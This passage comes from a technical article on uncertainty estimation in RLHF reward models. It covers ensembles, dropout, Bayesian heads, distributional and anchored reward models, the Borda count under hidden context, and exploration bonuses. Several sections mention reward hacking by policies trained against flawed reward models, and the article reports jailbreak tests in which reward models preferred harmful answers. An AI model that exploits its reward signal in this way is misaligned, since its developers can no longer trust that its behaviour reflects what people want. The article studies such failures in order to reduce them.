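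Dropout makes the wrong reply look more uncertain here. Switching off each feature with probability 0.1, and scaling up the rest to compensate, gives a spread of 0.23 for the accurate long reply, which people judged 100 times, and 0.16 for the accurate short one, which they never saw. In a linear head, the spread from dropout depends on the size of the weights and features, not on $H$. A deep network trained with dropout is more complicated, but it isn't guaranteed to avoid the problem.

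In this example, the comparisons don't constrain the difference between the two weights, so each linear head in an ensemble keeps the difference it started with. The heads therefore disagree about what the data leaves undetermined, as they should. Ordinary regularisation would slowly erase this disagreement by pulling all weights towards zero, so *RewardUQ* instead pulls each head towards its own random starting point.

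### Measuring the quality of the estimates

A reward model's win rate is the share of test comparisons in which it gives the preferred reply the higher reward. To bring in uncertainty, *RewardUQ* puts an interval around each reward, from $r-cu$ to $r+cu$ for some constant $c$, and calls a prediction confident if the two replies' intervals don't overlap. A good model should often be confident and right, and seldom confident and wrong. With $W$ for the win rate, and $CT$ and $CF$ for the shares of all comparisons that are confidently true and confidently false, the ranking score is

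$$RS_\alpha=\frac{CT}{W+\alpha(1-W)}-\frac{CF}{(1-W)+\alpha W}$$

*RewardUQ* sets $\alpha$ to 0.2. Suppose a model is right in 80% of comparisons, and is confident in half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones. Then $CT$ is 0.40, $CF$ is 0.04, and the score is 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that reported no uncertainty would be confident every time and score 0.40. The ranking score therefore depends on both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and can favour a model that doesn't estimate uncertainty.

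The interval rule can also overstate the uncertainty about a comparison. In the worked example, an inaccurate reply of length 3 and an accurate one of length 4 differ by (1, 1), the combination that people compared 100 times, so the uncertainty about the difference in reward is only 0.22. But each reward on its own has an uncertainty of about 2.2, so the intervals overlap and the prediction counts as unconfident.

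The evaluation also measures calibration. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency, taken over groups of predictions with similar probabilities. If a model predicts preferences with 80% probability and is right 70% of the time, the gap for that group is 10 percentage points. *RewardUQ* adds a version for the upper and lower bounds on the preference probability, where an error counts only if the observed frequency falls outside the bounds.

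A reward model can have perfect calibration, in both its predictions and its uncertainty bounds, without having learned anything about preferences. *RewardUQ* counts every comparison in both orders, so a model that always gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred has no calibration error, and bounds of 0% and 100% on that chance are never wrong. Low calibration errors are evidence of a good model only if it is also often confident and right.

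### RewardUQ's comparison

The researchers, at ETH Zurich, compared four methods in February 2026.

| Method | Settings | Runs of the reward model's main network per reply | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units | 1 | 32 billion parameters |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 members of rank 16 | 8 | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 masks | 1 | 4 billion |
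| Bayesian linear head | One head with a Laplace approximation | 1 | 32 billion |

The researchers started from Qwen3, general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They also used Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. They used UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons, to choose settings such as the learning rate, and discarded settings with poor calibration. They also trained on sets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested all the models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

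The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that freeze the language model did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. With a general-purpose Qwen3 model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the model's features. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models, so *RewardUQ* argues that they could have improved their results just by choosing a better starting model.

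Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with an error mostly below 0.1. The error of the bounds was typically below 0.04 but rose sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter model. Small models made most of their predictions close to 50% and were slightly overconfident in the rest.

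Some of the advantage of a better starting model must come from accuracy alone, since the ranking score rises with the win rate even when uncertainty adds nothing. But the separate figures show that reward-trained models also had a better balance of confident correct predictions to confident errors, so accuracy isn't the whole explanation. To keep the Bayesian head fast enough to be practical, the researchers left out the weights $w_i$. These are never larger than 0.25, so omitting them treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as it was. In the worked example, this would lower the uncertainty of the accurate long reply from 0.22 to 0.10 but wouldn't change the uncertainty in the direction that no comparison covered. When they built the intervals, they also multiplied the Bayesian head's uncertainty by 0.5, compared with 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, which narrowed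 its intervals further.

*RewardUQ* didn't test the uncertainty estimates during policy training. The replies in RewardBench are fixed, and none came from a policy being optimized against the reward model.

### A design with both kinds of uncertainty

All of these methods estimate epistemic uncertainty. Other reward models output a variance for each reply, mainly to capture noise and disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also from February 2026, tries to represent both in one model, BNRM. Its reward is a sum over 1,024 factors:

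$$r(x,y)=\sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k$$

The strength $\theta_k$ of each factor depends on the reply, and the weight $\Phi_k$ is the same for all replies. Both are random and can't be negative. The paper treats the randomness of $\theta$ as aleatoric, because it stands for ambiguity in people's preferences, and the randomness of $\Phi$ as epistemic, because it stands for ignorance about how much each factor matters. If all of these quantities are independent, the law of total variance gives

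$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\underbrace{\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\Phi_k^2]\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\theta_k]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

For one factor whose strength has mean 2 and variance 0.5, and whose weight has mean 1 and variance 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.55 and the epistemic part is 0.40.

The priors are Gamma distributions, which push most factors toward zero. The language model predicts the shape of each reply's factor distributions. Variational inference fits these distributions and those of the weights together, using the Weibull distribution because it is easy to sample. These additions increased training time by 7.7% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 1.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one, far less than an ensemble would.

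With 40,000 training comparisons and a small Gemma model, BNRM predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 68.8% for a standard reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble of three. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, BNRM reached 71.8% and the standard model 66.0%. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.12 for BNRM and 0.49 for the standard model.

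The researchers also trained two 8-billion-parameter language models with BNRM as the reward. They report that average scores on eight benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 75.0% for one and from 55.7% to 62.3% for the other. But the individual scores they list for the original models average 67.5% and 62.1%, so the gains were 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two of the eight benchmarks account for nearly all of the larger gain. In a small blind test, two experts preferred the first trained model's answers 51% of the time and the original model's 31% of the time.

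BNRM thus seems to be a more accurate and less biased reward model, but it is unclear how much its uncertainty contributes. Pushing most factors to zero would discourage reliance on length even if the model kept no distribution. The experiments don't check whether BNRM's uncertainty is larger where its rewards are wrong, and there is some reason to doubt that it is. A reply so unusual that it activated no factors would get a reward near zero, which is at least a safe error, but the reward would have almost no variance, so the model would appear certain about something it had never seen.

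### Whether disagreement tracks error

In 2022, Gleave and Irving ran the missing check on ensembles by testing whether members disagreed most where the ensemble's average prediction was most wrong. To know the right answers exactly, they first trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities.

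Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among an ensemble's members predicted its errors only weakly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for three members and at most 0.36 for 42, and even the higher figure explains only about 13% of the variation. Picking comparisons by disagreement also worked no better than picking them at random. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. An ensemble can therefore accurately predict how often it will be wrong overall without identifying which predictions are wrong. Lack of centring can't explain the result, because they measured disagreement between predicted probabilities, where any constant added to a member's rewards cancels out.

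The reward models in an ensemble may be too alike if they all come from one pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and training five reward models from each. All 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on familiar data. On the replies that one model ranked highest, however, models from the same pretraining run agreed with it much more than models from other runs did. An ensemble that shares its pretraining therefore underestimates its uncertainty. Separate pretraining gives better estimates but takes far more compute, and the members of these ensembles still shared some errors when used in policy training.

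Since 2022, starting models have improved, and adding ensemble members now takes little compute. Gleave and Irving speculated that thousands of members might be enough, and small heads make such numbers more realistic. But heads on one frozen model have even more in common than the members of Gleave and Irving's ensembles did. The good calibration in *RewardUQ* doesn't overturn Gleave and Irving's finding either, because their ensemble was also well calibrated. *RewardUQ* also reports confident errors, which is closer to the right test, but it doesn't report how well uncertainty ranks errors.

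Recent work on world models, networks that predict what will happen next in an environment, has found a similar weakness. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 in situations like those in training and 0.03 under random actions. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found that for ensembles on shared frozen features, the correlation fell from 0.56 for predictions one step ahead to about 0.2 after eleven to fifteen steps. Reward models may behave differently, but Eisenstein and colleagues give a reason to expect the same weakness. Neither ensembles nor dropout measures how far a reply is from the training data, and far from that data all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They note that this may also apply to epistemic neural networks, which imitate a large ensemble by feeding random inputs to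 one network. The Bayesian linear head does respond to distance in the embedding, as the very long reply showed, but it misses differences that the embedding does not record.

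## Reward models that represent disagreement and noise

If a reply pleases half of all users and displeases the other half, an ensemble of reward models will, after enough ratings, give it a reward of 0 with almost no uncertainty, just as it would for a reply that leaves everyone indifferent. Other reward models output a distribution of rewards for each reply, which is meant to stay wide for the divisive reply however much data there is.

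People often disagree when they rate the same reply. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, examined two datasets in which several people judged the same replies. In HelpSteer2, where people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, 43% of replies had ratings at least two points apart, and 24% had both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, where people compared pairs of replies, annotators took opposite sides on 46% of pairs. They agreed far more about harmlessness, giving identical judgements in 87% of cases.

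*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes answer without having any preference, so an even split in their answers doesn't always reflect firmly held, conflicting values.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgement but doesn't reach the reward model hidden context. It may be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the instructions that the annotator was following, or a momentary slip. They write the reward of reply $a$ as $r(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. In any given context, a person picks the reply with the higher reward, so the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$ is

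$$P(a \succ b)=\Pr_z\big[r(a,z)>r(b,z)\big]$$

with ties counting as half a win.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with made-up rewards, that mentioning the grant has a reward of −1 for the 80% of users from richer families, who find it a small nuisance, and 10 for the other 20%. Leaving it out has a reward of 0 for everyone. Mentioning the grant then has an expected reward of 1.2, but users prefer the reply without it in 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores that reply higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

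If the grant were worth only 2 to poorer students, its expected reward would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be better on average, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank replies by expected reward, even with unlimited data.

### What standard training computes instead

They also prove that standard training ranks replies by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. For $n$ replies, this is the average share of comparisons that a reply wins:

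$$BC(a)=\frac1n\sum_{b}P(a \succ b)$$

The sum includes the comparison of $a$ with itself, which counts as one half. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

The proof depends on the fact that, without regularisation, the best Bradley-Terry fit makes each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Raising a reply's reward always raises its predicted wins, so replies with more actual wins must have higher rewards. Regularisation changes the rewards but not their order.

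Suppose 60% of users are experts and 40% are novices, and a chatbot can explain something in three ways.

| | Technical explanation | Worked example | One-line summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for experts | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for novices | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Fitted Bradley-Terry reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The technical explanation has the highest expected reward, and 60% of users prefer it to each of the others. But the worked example gets the highest fitted reward, because every user prefers it to the summary. The model predicts that 58% of users will prefer the worked example to the technical explanation, when only 40% do. If the developers left the summary out of the training data, the technical explanation would get the higher fitted reward, so the order of two replies can depend on a third that nobody considers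 the best.

Annotators can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the experts falsely say they prefer the summary to the worked example, the worked example's Borda count falls to 0.43 and the technical explanation wins. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives people a reason to do this.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it amounts to replacing each reward with its percentile among the rewards that the same person gives, then averaging the percentiles. This hurts the students who badly need the grant, but it also stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the result. If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every reply's reward, such as independent normal errors with equal variance, the Borda count and the expected reward rank the replies in the same order.

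### Three forms of output

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, trains a reward model to output the distribution of $r(a,z)$ over hidden contexts. In the mean-and-variance version, the distribution is Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The model predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

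where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices.

The categorical version divides the range of rewards into evenly spaced levels $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and outputs a probability for each. Its likelihood adds up all the ways in which $a$ can land on a higher level than $b$, plus half of the ties:

$$P(a \succ b)=\sum_{i>j}p_i(a)\,p_j(b)+\tfrac12\sum_i p_i(a)\,p_i(b)$$

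A reward model can mispredict preferences if its distribution has the wrong form. Reply A is worth +1 to half of all users and −1 to the other half, so half of them prefer it to reply C, which is worth 0.2 to everyone. A Gaussian with A's true mean and variance predicts 42%, because it puts most of A's probability near 0, where no user's reward lies. A categorical model with reward levels 0.2 apart can represent A exactly and predicts 50%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a continuous distribution on a bounded interval and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every reply has a Gumbel distribution of the same shape.

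The third form outputs quantiles, the values below which given fractions of the rewards fall. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, learns them from absolute ratings instead of comparisons. For a rating $l$ and an estimate $q$ of quantile $\tau$, the loss is

$$\ell_\tau(l,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(l-q) & \text{if } l\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-l) & \text{if } l<q\end{cases}$$

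At $\tau=0.9$, the loss penalizes guessing too low nine times as much as guessing too high by the same amount, so the best estimate is a value that 90% of ratings fall below. The loss is not a likelihood and assumes nothing about the distribution's shape. Dorka's model estimates 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety. A second network then weights the attributes according to the prompt and averages their quantiles.

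Averaging the attributes can hide a conflict between them. If everyone rates a reply 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two have equal weight, every quantile of the combined reward is 0.5 and the reply appears uncontroversial. On the RewardBench benchmark, the quantile model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts one number per attribute. Dorka suspects that the quantile model handles conflicting labels better, but leaves it to future work to train on several raw, conflicting annotations of the same reply.

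A Gaussian has only one peak, categories are only as fine as their levels, and separately estimated quantiles can come out in the wrong order. *Diffusion Reward Models* introduces a model designed to avoid these weaknesses. It turns random noise into sample rewards, 32 for each reply, and can represent a distribution of any shape. The samples formed several separate peaks for 63% of replies with polarised helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of replies whose ratings were at most one point apart.

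The diffusion model averaged 66.2 over six benchmark scores, compared with 64.1 for a version of the quantile model and 66.1 for a Gaussian model. Its lead over the quantile model comes from a single benchmark. On the other five scores, it averaged 63.9 and the quantile model averaged 64.7. A more flexible distribution therefore doesn't clearly improve the ranking of replies, although it may describe the disagreement better.

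### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on an Anthropic dataset with a known hidden context. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model is trained on both halves without labels showing which instruction applied.

To measure how much the hidden context mattered, they computed the share of the variance in reward that the visible text explains:

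$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[s^2(a)]}$$

For the mean-and-variance model, this value was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical model's values also fell, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. Both models therefore detected that the combined data mixed two standards. The absolute values are less informative, since the categorical model's value for harmlessness alone equals the mean-and-variance model's value for the combined data.

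The second test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Many work by making the goal of being helpful conflict with the goal of avoiding harm. Each prompt was paired with a safe response and a harmful one, and the researchers counted how often the reward model gave the harmful one a higher score. They scored each response by either the mean of its distribution or, to avoid risk, the 1st percentile.

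| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 1st percentile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
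| Categorical, using the 1st percentile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without risk aversion, both distributional models did worse than the standard one. Representing the disagreement helped only when the score used it, which is consistent with the earlier argument about averages. Scoring by the 1st percentile lowered the rate from the standard model's 25.1% to 20.3% and 13.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 1.8 and 2.0 percentage points. Harmful answers to these prompts tend to have a high mean because they are helpful, and a high variance because the two standards disagree about them.

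A developer who knows which instruction each annotator followed could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and choose how to combine them. The distributional models are useful when nobody recorded that information. The test scored only existing responses. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on these rewards, so the table doesn't show how one would behave.

Avoiding whatever people disagree about makes sense for jailbreaks, where disagreement is a sign of harm, but it doesn't help the students in the original example. Even if the reward model predicted every user's reward exactly, the 1st percentile for mentioning the grant would be −1, against 0 for leaving it out. A Gaussian summary makes this worse. The rewards have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, which puts the Gaussian's 1st percentile at −9.0, although nobody loses more than 1. The large benefit to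 poorer students raises the variance, which lowers the reply's score.

### Why comparisons leave the variance undetermined

The Gaussian model has a more basic problem. Suppose two replies have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 each. The model predicts that the first wins with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)$, or 76%. If the means are 10 and 0 and the standard deviations are 10, the prediction is again 76%. In general, for any constant $b$ and any positive factor $c$,

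$$\frac{(c\mu_1+b)-(c\mu_2+b)}{\sqrt{c^2s_1^2+c^2s_2^2}}=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}$$

so no number of comparisons can determine $b$ or $c$. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, call this non-identifiability. The Bradley-Terry model has only the first half of the problem, because it fixes the size of the noise and leaves just the constant free.

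People normally compare replies to the same prompt, so $b$ and $c$ can even differ from one prompt to another. There is also little data for each prompt. With $n$ replies, the model has to estimate $n$ means and $n$ standard deviations, or $2n-2$ unknowns after setting $b$ and $c$ aside, from $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Two replies provide one probability for two unknowns, and it takes at least four replies to have as many pairs as unknowns. With fewer than four, the network has to generalise from other prompts.

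Multiplying the rewards of all replies to a prompt by the same positive factor doesn't change which reply has the highest mean or the highest 1st percentile. But multiplying every reward by 10 makes the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward, and a rule that discards replies whose variance exceeds a fixed limit will discard different ones. The factor cancels in $r^2$ only if it is the same for all prompts.

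Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two quality thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$, which they call anchors. For each reply, let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that its reward reaches each threshold. Under the Gaussian model, $q_k=\Phi\big((\mu-\tau_k)/s\big)$. Writing $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ turns this into two linear equations, $\mu-\tau_k=s\,z_k$, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

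If a reward of 0 counts as acceptable and a reward of 1 as good, and 84% of people find a reply at least acceptable while 50% find it good, then $z_1$ is 0.99 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both about 1. If 98% find another reply at least acceptable and 50% find it good, $z_1$ is 2.05, and the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is only 0.49. One threshold wouldn't be enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation, because the first reply's 84% also fits a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10.

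Training minimises the usual loss on comparisons plus a weighted loss for predicting whether each reply is below both thresholds, between them or above both. Fang and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness conditions, the estimated means and standard deviations converge to the true ones at a rate that depends on the size of the smaller dataset.

They then trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets with several judgements per comparison. Without anchors, the Gaussian model did about as well as Bradley-Terry, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Anchors weakened that correlation. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench was 72% with Bradley-Terry, 73% with the plain Gaussian model and 78–82% with anchors. On a second benchmark of human preferences, however, two of the anchored models trained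 on MultiPref scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. Most of the benefit on RewardBench remained when only half of the anchor labels were available.

Fang and colleagues also trained a small language model against these rewards and used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The plain Gaussian model soon led to reward hacking, while the anchored ones gave stable results.

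The weak point of these experiments is the source of the anchor labels. In the theory, $q_1$ and $q_2$ can represent the shares of people who would rate a reply above each threshold. In the experiments, another reward model or a DeepSeek language model scored each reply, and the thresholds were set at two quantiles of those scores. The labels therefore contain no information about how much people disagree. They also gave the method a capable model's rating of each reply, which the baselines lacked, and that alone could explain much of the gain in accuracy. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same extra labels would be a fairer baseline.

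### What each variance measures

Two reward models that each output a mean and a standard deviation can differ in what the standard deviation measures. The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model of Lou and colleagues learns from absolute ratings of several attributes, and its standard deviation is large where ratings lie far from the predicted mean. If each reply has only one rating, the standard deviation measures the spread of ratings across replies that the network treats as similar. It therefore combines differences between annotators with differences in quality that the network has failed to learn.

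The result also depends on the training loss. Lou and colleagues first maximise the likelihood of the ratings, which gives the standard deviation a reason to match the spread. Their alternative draws a random reward from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating $R$. On average, that loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+s\varepsilon-R)^2\big]=(\mu-R)^2+s^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The loss is always lower for a smaller $s$, whatever the annotators do, and in practice $s$ shrank to about 0.01. Yet this version scored 92.9 on RewardBench, against 92.0 for a model with no distribution at all and 91.7 for the likelihood version. The best predictor of preferences was thus the one whose variance carried the least information about disagreement, so a distributional model's benchmark score isn't evidence that its distribution is right.

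Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, learn the variance from comparisons alone. They draw a Gaussian reward for each reply and then apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference:

$$P(a \succ b)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(d)\big],\qquad d\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_a-\mu_b,\;s_a^2+s_b^2\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry step adds noise of a fixed size, so multiplying all the means and standard deviations by 10 now changes the predictions. But this does little to solve the problem of scale. With means of 1 and 0 and no variance, the model predicts that the first reply wins 73% of the time. It predicts almost the same with means of 2 and 0 and a variance of 3.8 each. Under a standard approximation to this formula, larger gaps between means can be offset by larger variances in the same way for any number of replies at once.

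Sun and colleagues don't use the variance directly, because it means little without knowing how far apart the means are. They define a reply's uncertainty as the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of many other replies. For two Gaussians, the overlap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right)$$

This overlap has the advantage of staying the same when everything is rescaled, but it makes a response with an extreme score look certain. The strange response C from the first section scored 10 when the others scored about 0. If every standard deviation is 1, C's overlap with the others is about 0.000004, so a penalty on overlap would barely lower its score. The measure would flag C only if the model had already given it a very wide distribution.

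When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, the uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should for noisy labels. They take this as evidence that the measure captures aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty was also 48–110% higher for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat, which they take as evidence that it captures epistemic uncertainty. But if the same number rises in both cases, a developer can't use it to tell whether to collect more data. The likelihood also doesn't guarantee that the variance will rise on unfamiliar text. Lou and colleagues found a similar rise with unfamiliar arithmetic, but both results come from particular tests.

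Labels can also disagree because of the annotators rather than the reply. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) assumes one reward function for everyone and multiplies the difference in reward by a reliability factor that depends on the annotator's background. This model has its own scale problem, since doubling every reliability and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. The paper solves it by fixing part of the reliability formula in advance. But if 60% of people want blunt advice and 40% want gentle advice, the model can only treat the minority as unreliable or as consistently choosing the worse reply.

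### Separate rewards for separate groups

When people want different things, a variance shows that they disagree but not who wants what. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent should instead learn a set of complete reward functions, including one that suits each group.

Suppose a robot's route passes through two of three places, A, B and C. Half of the users give A and B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, and the other half give the opposite rewards. Each place on its own is equally likely to have a reward of 0 or 1, so a model with a separate distribution for each place treats all three alike. But a route through A and B gives one group a total of 2 and the other 0, while a route through B and C gives both groups 1. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that separate distributions are enough for a chatbot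 that gives a single reply, because the reply's risk can be calculated from its own distribution.

The method starts with many random candidate reward functions and shuffles all the recorded comparisons. It keeps the candidates that get the first comparison right, then those among them that get the second right, and so on, skipping any comparison that all the remaining candidates get wrong. The last remaining candidate joins the next generation. Each new shuffle gives different comparisons priority, so candidates that fit a minority's preferences can also be selected. The algorithm then makes small random changes to the selected candidates and repeats the process.

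The justification is a theorem that, if the data contains no noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal. This roughly means that no alternative satisfies more of the recorded preferences without giving up some that the policy already satisfies. With noisy data, the same procedure can also keep candidates that merely fit someone's mistakes.

In a grid world where one group preferred the top door and the other the bottom door, the method found a policy for each group without information about who belonged to which. A set of policies trained in the ordinary way served only one group. On the jailbreak test, the average of the learned reward functions scored the harmful response higher 17.6% of the time, the lowest rate of any method without risk aversion. Using the 10th percentile across the set instead of the average gave a rate of 15.0% and 65.7% accuracy on helpfulness. The categorical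 model with risk aversion did slightly better on both, at 13.4% and 66.2%, though it used the 1st percentile. The evidence for separate reward functions is therefore stronger for tasks with several steps than for single replies.

With a reward function for each group, a system still needs a way to choose when everyone must get the same reply. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diversity can still select one target and discard other acceptable answers. One proposal, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of the worst-off group. For the college chatbot, this rule would leave out the grant, because mentioning it gives richer students −1 and leaving it out gives everyone 0. A rule that minimises the largest loss to any group, compared with that group's favourite reply, would mention the grant, because the largest loss would be 1 instead of 10. Both rules need rewards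 that are comparable between groups, which preference comparisons alone don't provide.

If the chatbot can find out who the user is, it may not need a compromise. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use a small number of one group's comparisons to pick a reward function from the set. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that many other personalisation methods need annotators' identities during training. However, anonymous data can't distinguish some populations. In the example with three places, the two groups want exactly opposite things, so every comparison between routes splits evenly. The same would happen if half of the users liked A and C and the other half liked B. To tell these populations apart, developers would need to know which comparisons came from the same person, though not who that person was.

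## Exploration: seeking information about what is rewarded

An agent that will serve many users can do better overall by giving one of them a reply that looks slightly worse than the best, because what it learns may improve every later reply. To make an agent explore, designers often add a bonus to the estimated reward of options it is uncertain about. Whether this helps depends on the kind of uncertainty the bonus measures.

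Suppose the chatbot with replies A, B and C sees each user's reward after replying, and picks the reply with the highest score, which is the mean reward plus a bonus of half the standard deviation. If the standard deviation covers all uncertainty, A and B both start with a score of 0.5 and C with 0.2. One user's rating is enough to remove the uncertainty about B. If everyone turns out to dislike B, the chatbot switches to A. A's standard deviation stays at 1 however many people rate it, so the chatbot keeps giving A forever and earns 0.2 less reward per user, on average, than it would with C. If the bonus covers only epistemic uncertainty, A scores 0, so the chatbot tries B once and then stays with B or C, whichever is better.

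Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that seeks surprises and therefore never leaves a television showing static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to 1991, when Schmidhuber's early curious agents received their own prediction errors as a reward. The first remedy was to reward only errors that shrink over time. Hou, An and Du (2025) return to that idea in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They do so because separating the two kinds of uncertainty directly requires either strong assumptions or so much data that noise dominates early exploration. Their agent receives a bonus equal to the drop in its prediction error since its model was last updated. The error on static never drops, so watching static earns no bonus. These agents are uncertain about what will happen next rather than how much reward it will bring, but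 an agent learning about reward can also get stuck on noise.

### Three rules for deciding what to try

Suppose there is a fourth reply, D, and it is equally likely that 80% or 20% of users like it. Its mean reward is then either 0.6 or −0.6, so its expected reward is 0, while the safe alternative, C, has a mean reward of 0.2. An agent that always picks the highest expected reward gives C, learns nothing about D and so keeps giving C. If 80% of users do like D, the agent gets 0.4 less reward per user than it could. This gap between the best option's mean reward and the chosen option's is called regret.

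Let $p$ be the probability that D is the good kind. Each user who likes D multiplies the odds by 4, and each user who dislikes it divides them by 4.

The first rule is optimism, which means the agent scores each option by the highest mean reward that is still plausible. If "plausible" means a probability of at least 5%, D scores 0.6 and the agent keeps giving it until dislikes outnumber likes by three. If D is bad, the agent gives it to five users on average before dropping it. There is a 1 in 64 chance that the agent permanently drops a good D after an unlucky run.

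Most versions of optimism don't start from a list of hypotheses. The UCB1 algorithm (for "upper confidence bound") uses only the average reward so far, $\hat\mu(a)$, and the number of tries, $N(a)$. In round $t$, with rewards between 0 and 1, it picks the option with the highest

$$U_t(a)=\hat\mu(a)+\sqrt{\frac{3\ln t}{2N(a)}}$$

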